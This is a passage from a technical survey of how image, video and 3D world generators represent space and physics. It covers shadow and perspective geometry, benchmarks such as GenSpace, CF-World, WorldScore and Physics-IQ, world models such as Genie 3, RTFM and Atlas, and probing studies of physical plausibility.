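Ding attributes this to the edits changing only the activations at the balls, when the floor, shadows and background also determine the viewpoint. Chen and colleagues had changed activations across the whole image, which may be why their adjustments worked better, though moving a picture's contents is also easier than turning the camera. Ding's steering test covered only eight pictures, so it isn't strong evidence that such control is impossible. It does show that later layers can depend on a representation that fails to control the scene. Similarly, *StitchEdit* (2026), a study of image editing, cites earlier work in which generators didn't use the depth information they were given when their training didn't require it.

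A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may be lost or the network may have reorganised it into a form the probe can't read. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) examined how information about the prompt seems to fade in the deeper layers of recent generators, including FLUX and Qwen-Image. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers tried several stronger probes and also fed the prompt information back into later layers. Feeding it back partly restored both the probe scores and the quality of the pictures, which is better evidence of a real loss than the probe scores alone.

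### Choosing the viewpoint through the prompt

In *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) found a way to control the camera viewpoint in Stable Diffusion without changing the model's weights. A text prompt reaches the image generator as lists of numbers, one per token. Their method, ViewNeTI, trains a small network to turn a camera position into one more such list, which acts as a made-up word for that viewpoint. In the basic experiment, the network learned from a few photographs of a single object.

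The made-up words produced convincing pictures from new positions between the training cameras. Burgess and colleagues argue that six photographs are too few to teach Stable Diffusion viewpoint control from scratch, so it must already have had that ability, along with some representation of the scene. But outside the range of the training cameras, the object looked right but had the wrong orientation. They consider this a problem only for applications, but it also weakens their interpretation, because a small network that had found a general camera control should be able to turn the camera beyond that range. The network may instead have learned a smooth path between a few familiar views.

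A second experiment used one shared set of viewpoint words, trained on 88 scenes, and a separate word for each scene. The viewpoint words worked beyond a single training view and partly carried over to new objects, such as a teddy bear, though the backgrounds still resembled the training photographs. This is better evidence that the words act as a general viewpoint control, but the experiment required many more photographs with known camera positions.

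Stable Diffusion starts each picture from new noise and keeps no activations from the last one, so anything that carries over between pictures has to be in its inputs. A scene word, separate from the viewpoint words, stores part of the scene outside the network, much as a scene file does for a coding agent. Combining it with different viewpoint words should give several pictures of the same scene.

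Burgess and colleagues tested how well this works by learning a scene word from a single photograph and generating other views. On a measure of visual similarity where lower is better, ViewNeTI scored 0.378, beating four methods that build an explicit 3D representation, the best of which scored 0.421. On a pixel-by-pixel comparison where higher is better, ViewNeTI scored 10.9 decibels and the best of the four scored 16.5, which means ViewNeTI's squared error was about 3.6 times as large. Its pictures looked sharp and realistic, but the generator invented some details and often placed the object slightly wrongly.

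## Where generated images break the rules of space

An image generator can have depth information in its activations and still draw a room that couldn't exist. We can check the finished picture for such errors because every photograph of a single real space obeys certain geometric constraints, regardless of the camera's position.

### Vanishing points and shadows

The kerbs and rooflines of a straight street are parallel in space, but in a picture they converge on a single vanishing point. Take a line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After s steps along the line, its image is at

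x = f(X₀ + sa)/(Z₀ + sc),  y = f(Y₀ + sb)/(Z₀ + sc).

As s grows, the starting point matters less, and the projected point approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit depends only on the direction, so parallel lines all approach the same point. If c is 0, the lines stay parallel in the picture, as the vertical edges of a building do when the camera is level.

Shadows obey a related constraint. A lamp, a point that blocks its light and that point's shadow lie on a straight line in space. Projection keeps straight lines straight, so the three also lie on a line in the image. A line drawn in the image from any shadow point through the point that casts it must therefore lead to the lamp, even if the lamp is outside the frame. The sun's rays are nearly parallel, so in sunlight these lines meet at the rays' vanishing point.

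Suppose a camera with a focal length of 30 mm stands 1.5 m above a flat yard at night. A lamp hangs 2.5 m above the ground at (0, 1, 4), with heights measured from the camera. Two posts, each 1.25 m tall, have their tops at (−1, −0.25, 5) and (1, −0.25, 6). The posts are half as high as the lamp, so each post top is halfway between the lamp and the tip of its shadow. The tips are therefore at (−2, −1.5, 6) and (2, −1.5, 8). The projection equations give these positions in the image, in millimetres:

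| Point | Left post | Right post |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the shadow | (−10, −7.5) | (7.5, −5.6) |
| Top of the post | (−6, −1.5) | (5, −1.25) |
| Lamp | (0, 7.5) | (0, 7.5) |

The three points in each column lie on a line. If a generator draws the tip of the right-hand shadow 2.5 mm too far to the right, the line from that tip through the top of the post passes 4.4 mm below the lamp, so no single lamp could cast both shadows. The 2.5 mm error in the image corresponds to 67 cm on the ground.

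### Why people miss the errors

A faulty shadow in a generated image can still start at the foot of its post and point roughly away from the light. To find the error, a viewer would have to extend two lines across the picture and check where they meet, often outside the frame. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) reports errors of this kind in pictures from DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI generator. Buildings and shadows were generally consistent locally but not across the whole picture, and reflections were often implausible. People are relatively insensitive to faulty perspective, according to the study.

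Kramer, Schwettmann and Sinha (2023), in *Intuitive Physics in Text-Conditional Image Generation*, photographed objects on a desk lit from one side, erased each object's surroundings and had DALL·E 2 fill them in. People rated the real shadows 5.1 out of 7 for correctness and the generated ones 4.7. This difference was not significant, which is weak evidence that the generated shadows were right. A parallel test with glass spheres produced the same average ratings from about twice as many judgments, and there the difference was significant. The real shadows' score of only 5.1 also suggests that people aren't good at recognising a correct shadow.

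Shadows can expose a generated image, but simple rules about them can mislead. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) gives a good example of inconsistent shadows, a picture where three girls' shadows fall behind them while a tree's shadow falls to its left. But the guide also objects to a picture because the shadows of two legs aren't parallel. Upright posts cast parallel shadows on flat ground, but legs at different angles don't, and even parallel shadows usually converge in a picture.

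### Detecting generated images from geometry alone

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors in hundreds of thousands of images. They captioned real photographs of rooms and streets and gave the captions to four generators of the time. Then they trained three classifiers to tell real images from generated ones without access to the pixels. One classifier received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines detected by software, and the third a perspective field. A perspective field records how each part of the image is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

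A classifier could detect generated images from cues unrelated to geometry, such as a generator's typical textures. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary pixel-based classifier first and tested the others on images it couldn't identify as real or generated. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. On indoor images where the pixel-based classifier did little better than chance (0.51), the line classifier scored 0.82. On the corresponding outdoor images, the perspective-field classifier scored 0.84. Across all tests of the main classifiers, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

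The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3. They also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, but not on those from DeepFloyd. The line and perspective classifiers tended to flag the same images, while the shadow classifier often flagged different ones.

These results show that generated images had unusual geometry, but not necessarily impossible geometry. If a generator tended to produce symmetrical rooms seen head-on, a classifier could learn that pattern even if every vanishing point was correct. Maps of the regions that influenced the classifiers highlighted some real errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights, but Sarkar and colleagues didn't count how many images contained such errors. They suggest that generators have trouble coordinating fine detail across long distances in an image, and that solving this may require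 a new design instead of more data.

### Do newer generators still fail?

Generated images contain vanishing-point errors, although there is no good recent count of them. *ControlVP* (2025) describes a method for correcting these errors and tests it on street scenes from three generators, including FLUX.1-dev. The researchers selected pictures that contained errors, so their test set doesn't show how common the errors are.

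The evidence on lighting is better. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used photographs of real rooms, each containing a grey sphere and lit from a known direction. They covered the sphere with a flat grey disc and asked 16 generators to paint a sphere there. Software then estimated the light's direction from the shading on the painted sphere and compared it with the direction for the real one. Lighting accuracy did not improve over the four years of generators tested, from the first Stable Diffusion to FLUX.2. The generators tended to light the sphere from the front, and their errors grew as the real light moved away from that position. Most did reproduce how the light varied across a room, so they weren't just copying the brightness of the nearest pixels.

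*PICABench* (2025), which tests whether edited images remain physically plausible, shows more progress. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to 67.0% for GPT-Image-1.5, and from 55.4% for Google's Nano Banana to 63.3% for Nano Banana Pro. These averages also cover things like deformation and cause and effect. On reflections alone, both newer models scored about 61%.

### Shadows on the right side but the wrong length

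In a real photograph, many things affect a shadow at once. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained small diffusion models on artificial images where a single formula determined it. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and showed a sun, a vertical pole and a shadow on the ground. By similar triangles, the length of the shadow is

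shadow = pole height × horizontal distance to the sun / (sun height − pole height).

A pole 8 pixels tall, with the sun 16 pixels up and 10 pixels to one side, casts a shadow of 8 × 10/(16 − 8) = 10 pixels. In one of three other tasks with similar rules, the heights of two rectangles had to be proportional to their distances from the left edge. In the other two, a pair of circles or a pair of squares had to have a fixed size ratio.

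After training on 4,000 images of the sun and pole, the model generated 2,000 new ones. About 30% lacked a required element. Only one image had the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. The lengths were less accurate. When Han and colleagues plotted the two sides of the formula against each other, R² was 0.85, compared with almost 1 for the same measurements on the training images. On the circles, R² was only 0.57. Training for ten times as long, using ten times as many images, doubling the resolution or switching to larger networks made little difference.

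The sun and pole task was also fairly easy. In the training images, the sun was always twice as high as the pole, so the shadow was as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole. The model didn't reproduce even this equality exactly. But because the sun's height never varied independently of the pole's, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could learn how shadows shorten as the sun climbs.

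Han and colleagues argue that the training objective causes these failures, and they support this with a proof for a simplified case in which two patches of an image contain patterns whose strengths, ζ and 1 − ζ, always add up to 1. They show that a simple network trained to remove noise never learns this relationship exactly. However, the network in the proof processes each patch separately, so it can't compare the two strengths while removing the noise. The networks in the experiments can combine information from the whole image, so the proof doesn't explain why they failed.

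Another part of their account is more convincing. A shadow that is one pixel too long changes only a few of the 1,024 pixels, so it hardly affects the squared error. To steer the model towards exact images, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish them from slightly wrong ones. The classifier was right only 60% to 80% of the time, and steering with it raised R² from 0.85 to 0.90.

### Requests for a particular arrangement

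A generated image can obey every rule of perspective and still not match the scene requested. In *GenSpace*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 1,800 text prompts and 1,800 editing instructions. Their software finds the objects in a generated image, estimates their depth and orientation and the properties of the camera, and reconstructs the objects' positions in 3D. It then compares this reconstruction with the request. An object gets full marks if it faces within 30 degrees of the right direction and none if it is off by more than 45 degrees. A distance gets full marks if it is within 33% of the requested value.

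The table gives scores out of 100 for text prompts. The last column shows how often the software's verdicts matched those of human annotators.

| Request | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | GPT-4o | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of an object from a given side | 40.4 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 87% |
| Object facing a given way | 31.1 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 86% |
| View of two objects from a given side | 12.3 | 13.7 | 25.0 | 86% |
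| Position relative to the camera | 63.4 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 96% |
| Position from another object's viewpoint | 13.2 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 73% |
| Two objects face to face, back to back or side by side | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 56% |
| Difference in size, in metres | 29.2 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 65% |
| Distance between objects | 30.7 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 71% |
| Distance from the camera | 32.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 66% |

GPT-4o almost always put an object on the correct side as seen from the camera. When the prompt described the position from another object's viewpoint, it did no better than choosing one of four sides at random, and it often swapped left and right. Generators tend to draw objects facing the viewer, and a dog facing the viewer has its left side on the right of the picture. GPT-4o scored only 1.8 on edits that required moving the camera around a scene with several objects.

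The low scores for measurements are less certain, because the software's judgments often differed from people's there too. The software also has to estimate distances in metres from a single image, where scale is ambiguous. Vision-language models would still have been less reliable. The software matched people's judgments on 76% of images overall, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Better training can improve some of these results. *SpatialFusion* (2026) describes a generator with added 3D geometry that scored over 70% on both kinds of single-object pose, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o.

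### Pictures under altered rules

Generators could pass many tests by reproducing familiar scenes. The CF-World benchmark, from *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes scenes that break familiar rules. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer comes, until he kills it at Thanksgiving. Each of the benchmark's 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. For a dropped ball, the ordinary prompt would describe a normal fall. The explicit prompt would state that gravity pulls to the left and that the ball flies left, and the implicit prompt would state only that gravity pulls to the left. The scenarios cover physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, so only some are about space.

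These are the average scores from 0 to 1, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

| Generator | Ordinary | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

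All 14 generators in the study did worse under altered rules. The scoring exaggerates the drop for weaker generators, because one that scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario gets zero on the other two versions.

Lei and colleagues attribute much of the drop to patterns learned from the training images, but their follow-up tests on ten open models suggest that these patterns are only part of the cause. They replaced realistic scenes with simple symbols and tested 33 rules in normal and altered form. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with normal rules and 0.52 with altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. If learned patterns were the main problem, these two models should have scored much higher with the normal rules, but they had trouble applying both kinds. Rare combinations of objects caused less difficulty, with every model scoring at least 0.80.

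### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or a misread prompt

Some of the failures in GenSpace come from misreading the prompt. GPT-4o often confused the left and right views of an object, but did much better when the prompt described the same picture by asking for the object to face left or right. It could draw both pictures but didn't reliably connect a request for a left or right view to the correct one. Misreading can't explain the errors in vanishing points and shadows. A prompt such as "row of buildings", which *ControlVP* used, leaves the perspective entirely to the generator.

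There is also evidence that generators have knowledge they don't fully use. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) gave 25 open image and video generators pairs of computer-generated scenes. In some pairs, the floor in the second picture was mirrored so that the shadows no longer matched the objects. In others, the reflections or the shading were wrong. Fukiage added noise to both pictures and measured how well each generator could estimate the noise. A larger error on the altered picture means that, by the generator's measure, the picture is less typical of its training images.

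People rated the naturalness of the same pictures. At best, the increase in a generator's error correlated at 0.64 with the drop in human ratings, so the network responds to many of the lighting faults that people notice. It may also be insensitive to the faults they miss. This response to faults doesn't guarantee correct shadows in new pictures. Fukiage found that removing a shadow altogether made the scene physically wrong but could still reduce the error, perhaps because a plain floor is easier to predict.

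Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for errors in exact relations. The models in the sun and pole experiment had no prompt to misread, and their training data showed almost nothing except the rule, but their accuracy stopped improving. Those models were small, and large generators might learn more precise relations from their much larger datasets.

Generators that reason in text before they draw could correct misreadings and work out consequences in advance. In CF-World, reasoning raised BAGEL's score on implicit prompts from 0.15 to 0.26. It raised the score slightly more, from 0.29 to 0.42, on explicit prompts, which already stated the outcome. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from describing the picture more clearly, and less from deducing what the new law implies.

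Results for newer generators are mixed. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tests them on 14 spatial tasks that they answer by drawing. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 54.5% and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 48.6%, while the language model GPT-5.4, answering in text, averaged 61.0%. On judging orientation, GPT Image 2 scored 52.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 67.5%. In *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (2026), generators drew a scene from a described camera position, and another model used the picture to answer questions. Pictures from Nano Banana lowered that model's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while those from Nano Banana Pro raised it by 5.7 but were still unreliable in difficult cases.

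When a reasoning generator succeeds, its language model may have supplied the answer while rewriting the prompt. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes a way to check this for tasks written on an image, such as sums or questions about a scene. After a language model rewrites the prompt, the researchers delete the answer and give the rest to the generator. If the generator still draws the right answer, it must have worked it out itself. The same method could test whether the generator can place shadows correctly when any mention of where they fall is deleted.

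## Video and 3D world generators

Image generators start every picture from new noise, so two pictures of the same room won't necessarily match. To create a world someone can explore, a generator has to produce frames in order, respond to camera movements or other actions, and keep some record of what has left the frame.

Suppose a camera stands 2 m from a table holding three cups and a burning candle, and 4 m from the wall behind the table. The camera turns away, waits, and turns back. The cups should still be there and the candle should be shorter. A system could get everything but the candle right by storing one photograph of the table and showing it again. The photograph would fail if the camera also stepped half a metre to the side before turning back, because the table should then shift twice as far in the image as the wall, which is twice as far away. Turning on the spot produces no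 such difference, because points on the same line of sight stay together whatever their distance.

### Time, camera and memory

Generators such as Sora remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can draw on every other. This helps to keep a short clip consistent, but it doesn't suit an interactive world, because the system would need to know the user's later movements before it finished the first frame. Interactive generators produce the frames in order instead:

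p(x₁, …, x_T | a₁, …, a_T) = Π p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ),

where xₜ is a frame and aₜ is the action or camera movement that leads to it. Each frame goes through its own denoising steps. The formula contains no separate state of the world, so the earlier frames have to serve as one.

Keeping all those frames takes a lot of computation. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second would require more than 100,000 tokens a second. At that rate, an hour of video would produce 360 million tokens, which the network would have to read for every new frame. A generator that keeps only the last minute avoids most of this computation, but it loses the table if the camera stays turned away for longer than that.

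Errors also accumulate, because each frame depends on earlier frames that the network generated. If the room grows by 0.1% with each frame, nobody will notice the change from one frame to the next, but at 24 frames per second the room will be 27% larger after ten seconds (1.001²⁴⁰ ≈ 1.27).

The form of the camera input affects both problems. A key press or an instruction such as "pan left" describes a change, and the system has to add up many changes to work out where the camera is. A camera pose gives the camera's position and orientation as numbers, so software can detect when the camera is back where it started, even if the pictures have drifted.

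### Worlds made one frame at a time

Google's Genie models take the user's controls as input. *Game Worlds on Tap* describes how Genie 2 generated each frame from earlier frames and keyboard input, so one network served as both the graphics engine and the physics engine. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Google DeepMind says it runs at 24 frames per second and has a visual memory of about a minute. The public version, Project Genie, creates the surroundings as the user moves. Google Labs calls it an early research prototype.

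If the camera turns away from the table for 20 seconds, the frames showing the table should still be within Genie 3's stated memory, so the network can use them to redraw the three cups. After five minutes, it may have to generate a new table, perhaps with four cups. In principle, the candle can burn down while out of view, because the network predicts what comes next, but Lu and colleagues found that generators often miss such changes. The step to the side is also hard for Genie 3, which did much worse on new views than on familiar ones in tests by Si and colleagues.

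RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model) also produces frames without building a 3D scene, but it stores every frame with its camera pose. To make a new frame, software retrieves stored frames from nearby poses and passes them to the network, a technique World Labs calls context juggling. While the camera faces away, the network uses frames of the opposite wall. When the camera turns back, the software retrieves the frames of the table, whether they are ten seconds or an hour old. The computation per frame no longer grows with the length of the visit, because the network processes only the retrieved frames.

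World Labs claims that users can interact with RTFM forever and that it will never forget the world. The retrieval system makes it plausible that the table will still be there when the user returns, but less plausible that it will keep its exact shape. The network converts the retrieved frames into activations and draws the new view from those. Nothing in this process forces it to give the table the same depth each time, and World Labs describes the poses as only a weak assumption that the world is three-dimensional. Mistakes can also persist, because a frame with a deformed cup stays in storage and influences later views.

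Retrieval doesn't help with the candle, because the stored frames show it at its old height. World Labs lists support for worlds that change over time as future work for RTFM. RTFM's memory resembles the lookup table of views discussed earlier, but it holds relatively few pictures, and a network fills in the views between them.

### Worlds stored as 3D files

Marble first generates a 3D space, which a renderer then turns into images. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), it accepts text, images, video or a rough 3D layout, and exports Gaussian splats, meshes or videos. Users can also edit a world, extend it or join it to another. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* contrasts this approach with models that generate a space as the user moves through it and leave nothing that can be explored later.

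When the camera turns back to the table, the renderer draws the same splats as before, so the cups appear at exactly the same pixels no matter how much time has passed. After the step to the side, the table and the wall shift by the amounts their stored depths require. The file format guarantees this consistency, so it is not evidence about memory in the network that made the file. The network still has to produce one set of shapes that looks right from many positions, which is difficult.

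The candle in such a file never gets shorter. *Game Worlds on Tap* described a similar limitation in an earlier World Labs system, which left physics, the player's character and other game mechanics to external software. Connecting Marble's meshes to a physics engine would let a cup fall, but someone would first have to separate the cup from the table and give it a weight.

### How Atlas combines the two

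World Labs' *Atlas* (September 2026) presents a model that can work in either way. Its input is a sequence that can contain text, images, depth maps and camera poses. Every image and depth map comes with a pose, so the model receives a set of pictures and the places they were taken from. World Labs calls this the spatial context.

To make a new view, Atlas starts with noise for the requested pose and removes it in steps, using the context throughout. This is the flow-matching form of diffusion described earlier. The finished view then joins the sequence and can influence the next one. In the example, the context starts with one photograph of the table. When the camera turns round, Atlas generates the unseen opposite wall. When the camera turns back to the table from half a metre to the side, the context still contains the table, the position it was seen from and the new position. Together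 these give the information needed to work out how far everything should shift. The network learned from data how to use that information, so the result may still be slightly wrong.

Atlas can also produce a depth map for each view. Software can then turn the pixels into points in space and use the poses to place the points from all the views in one coordinate system. For example, if the focal length is 30 mm and a cup appears at x = −7.5 mm in the first view with a depth of 2 m, the cup is half a metre to the left of the camera. From a second position half a metre to the right, it should appear at x = −15 mm with the same depth. If the second depth map gives 2.2 m instead, the cup's two copies end up about 22 cm apart. This error may not be visible in the two pictures, but the cup appears twice in the combined 3D scene. World Labs says that Atlas fills the remaining gaps and converts the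 points to Gaussian splats, the format Marble uses. The table then persists like any other object stored in a file.

Atlas has to invent whatever the input images don't show. In an example from World Labs, Atlas made an aerial view from one photograph of a garden and invented the surrounding buildings. Adding a second photograph determined how the cottage looked, and a third determined how the main house looked. World Labs also claims that a scene stays consistent however often the user changes the camera path. That should hold best for the parts shown in the input images. Two videos generated separately from one photograph of the table start from different noise, so they could show different walls behind the camera unless frames from the first video are added to the context of the second.

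The September announcement's examples of changing scenes start from recordings. Atlas can freeze a moment filmed by three to five cameras and show it from other angles, and it helps build simulations for robots from casual recordings. These examples don't show that it can generate a scene that changes while unobserved, such as a candle burning down. In November, World Labs announced a real-time version called Frameboy and released Atlas more widely, with editing tools and access for developers.

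### Company figures and independent tests

World Labs had outside raters compare how well Atlas and five other video generators follow a camera path. The raters preferred Atlas in 75% of comparisons with MiniMax H3, 81% with Gemini Omni Flash and 94% with Seedance 2.5. But Atlas received the path as exact numerical poses. The other models don't accept poses, so they received a description in words. The result shows that numerical poses are a good way to control a camera, but not that Atlas represents space better than the others. The raters also didn't judge whether objects were still there when the camera returned.

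The company's second test measured geometry. Atlas received several images with their camera poses and had to predict the 3D point shown by each pixel. Its average error over seven datasets was 2.5% of the distance, or 5 cm at 2 m, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models. One competitor did better on a dataset of large structures (4.0% against 4.2%), and Atlas's error on street scenes was 6.0%. World Labs ran the competing models itself, under the same conditions for all. The test covers only surfaces visible in the input, so it provides little evidence about the rooms Atlas invents.

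For an independent comparison of frame-based and 3D systems, the best-known benchmark is WorldScore, which Duan, Yu and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. Each of its 3,000 tests gives a system a starting picture, a description of what comes next and a camera path. Seven measures cover qualities such as camera control, agreement with the description and 3D consistency, and three more cover motion. The static score S is the average of the first seven. The dynamic score averages all ten,

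D = (7S + M₁ + M₂ + M₃)/10,

where M₁ to M₃ are the motion scores. WonderWorld, which builds explicit 3D scenes, had the highest static score in the original tests, 72.69. Its scenes don't move, so it got zero for motion, and its dynamic score was 0.7 × 72.69 = 50.88. The video generator CogVideoX scored 62.15 and 59.12. The ranking of the two therefore depends on whether the world has to change.

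Those tests predate Genie 3, RTFM, Marble and Atlas. Their camera paths also mostly move on to new scenes, so a high score for 3D consistency doesn't establish that a table will still be there when the camera returns to it. The studies by Lu and colleagues and by Si and colleagues test that directly.

### Physics in the finished videos

A world generator should not only keep a table in place but also make a cup knocked off it fall at the right speed. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with simulated videos to test whether generators learn such physical laws from video alone. Their diffusion models were very accurate on new videos with speeds and sizes within their training range. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor bigger networks solved the problem.

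The mistakes suggested that the models copied similar training cases. One model was trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right. When a video began with a slow ball rolling right, the model sometimes made it turn round and roll left. Colour had more influence than shape. A model that had seen balls in one colour and squares in another could turn a ball into a square if the ball was the squares' colour.

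The models did better with new combinations of familiar elements. As the number of object combinations in the training films rose from 6 to 60, the share of clearly wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%. A commercial generator trains on a vast range of scenes, so it may need to go beyond its data less often. The models in the experiment were also small and trained from scratch, and they are now two years old. The experiment remains useful because Kang and colleagues knew exactly what the training films contained, while nobody outside the companies knows this about commercial generators.

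Physics-IQ, the benchmark from Motamed's study, uses videos of real events, such as falling dominoes and flowing liquids. It has 66 scenarios, each filmed twice from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A generator receives the beginning of a video and has to continue it. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and in the real recording. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the recording as a second take of the same event. Of the generators originally tested, VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5%. Sora scored 10.0%, although its videos were the hardest for a language model to distinguish from real ones.

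Later systems scored much higher. In 2025, MAGI-1's developers reported scores of 30.2% when it started from a still picture and 56.0% when it started from a few seconds of video. A still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so some of the low scores reflect missing information rather than poor physics. The winning entry in a Physics-IQ contest later that year scored 62.6%. It compared several candidate videos using another network, Meta's V-JEPA 2, and favoured the most predictable. Its success suggests that generators can produce more accurate continuations than they usually do. The scoring counts only the filmed outcome, even though a domino, for example, could plausibly fall in several ways.

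### Physics inside a video generator

The contest result raises the possibility that a generator's network already contains information about plausibility and fails to use it well. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for it with probes. They needed the network's activations for videos known to be possible or impossible, but a generator normally starts from noise and makes its own video. So they ran the process backwards. In flow matching, each step of generation moves the latent Z a little way along a velocity v that the network estimates:

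Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ + Δt · v(Zₖ, tₖ).

Starting from a finished video, they subtracted the velocity step by step until they arrived at noise,

Zₖ ≈ Zₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(Zₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁),

and recorded the activations on the way. The second equation is approximate because it uses the velocity at the wrong end of the step. With 100 steps, the error was small enough for the original video to reappear, with minor flaws, when they ran the process forwards again.

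The test videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object disappearing behind a screen, changing shape while hidden or passing through something solid. A linear probe on the activations of WAN-1.3B, a small open video generator, classified 81.27% of the videos correctly, compared with 71.36% for probes on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2's lower score is surprising because Meta trained it to predict the hidden parts of a video in an abstract representation rather than to generate videos, and earlier work had found it good at recognising impossible events.

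The ten-point lead is partly due to averaging each network's scores over all its layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that V-JEPA 2 is close to chance on IntPhys in the first third of its layers and then jumps to between 85% and 95%. The weak early layers pull its average down. WAN's best layer reached 88.9% in the tests by Esmati and colleagues. The two studies trained their probes differently, so we can't tell from their figures which network is better, but the gap between the best layers would probably be much smaller.

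Esmati and colleagues also estimated a thrown ball's starting position and velocity from the activations, using videos made with the simulator of Kang and colleagues. R² was at least 0.99 for position in all three generators they tested, and between 0.88 and 0.99 for velocity. The activations therefore hold more than a yes-or-no signal about plausibility. However, both quantities are visible in the video, so this shows that the network tracks the ball, but not that it has learned the law of gravity.

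Two further results bear on whether the generators use the information. When the researchers added noise to one layer at a time during generation, the probe gave the resulting videos lower plausibility scores. Noise in the early layers of WAN had the largest effect, although the information was easiest to read from a much later layer. This result depends on the probe's own scores, and noise in an early layer probably damages many other things as well. The researchers also ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100. The reconstructed video still looked right, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the information belongs to the exact path from noise to video. If so, a generator that takes only a few steps may lack this information when it makes its own videos.

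### Does the network know more than it shows?

Esmati and colleagues use their paper's subtitle to describe models that "know more than they show", but their experiments support this less directly than the phrase suggests. They tested the probes on videos from benchmarks, not on the generator's own failed attempts, and the evidence that these generators break physical laws comes mainly from other studies. Demonstrating the claim would require a case where the model generates, say, a cup passing through a table while its activations indicate that the event is impossible.

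Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, raises a deeper objection. At every step, a diffusion model uses its activations to estimate the finished result. If a probe does better on the activations than on that estimate, the information may simply be easier to extract from the activations. Ghorbani set out to find hidden knowledge in models that generate human movement, where the physics follows exactly from the positions of the joints. He compared two equally well-tuned predictions of a property of the final movement:

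gain from the layer = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate).

The layers added at most 0.01 for balance and, on the corresponding accuracy measure, for whether the feet had left the ground. The estimate already contained almost all the information in the layers. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, for which one model's layers added about 0.08 early in denoising, but this gain faded as the movement took shape.

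Ghorbani also re-examined an important control for the video result. Esmati and colleagues had found that a linear probe on WAN's compressed video did no better than chance, and concluded that the network must create the information about plausibility itself. But a linear probe can miss a simple cue. When an object vanishes, a value in the latent might jump by +5 in one video and by −5 in another. No fixed weight can make both count as large, but the size of the jump is 5 in both. Ghorbani gave a linear probe the size of local changes between frames, and it picked the impossible video from a pair 78% of the time on IntPhys. Choosing between two videos is easier than judging one alone, so this figure isn't comparable with 81.27%. Still, the compressed video already contained a usable cue, which has more to do with sudden changes than with physics.

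The network may still help by making that cue easier to read. As with depth in image generators, a successful probe does not show how the network uses the information.

### How much depends on the probe

IntPhys 2 is harder, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and more objects hidden behind others. When Esmati and colleagues repeated their test on it, every network's score fell to between roughly 55% and 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2, slightly ahead on solid objects passing through each other and behind on objects that change their properties.

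Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, then showed that the ranking depends on the probe. Their linear probe received activations averaged over the whole video, while their attentive probe received the activations for each place and moment separately and could compare them. They tested the generator LTX-Video, the V-JEPA family and VideoMAE, which Tong and colleagues designed to reconstruct the missing pixels of a partly hidden video.

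On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. The four videos form six pairs, any of which could score highest, so guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time. On the second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), the probe has to classify both videos in a similar pair correctly, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
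|---|---|---|---|---|
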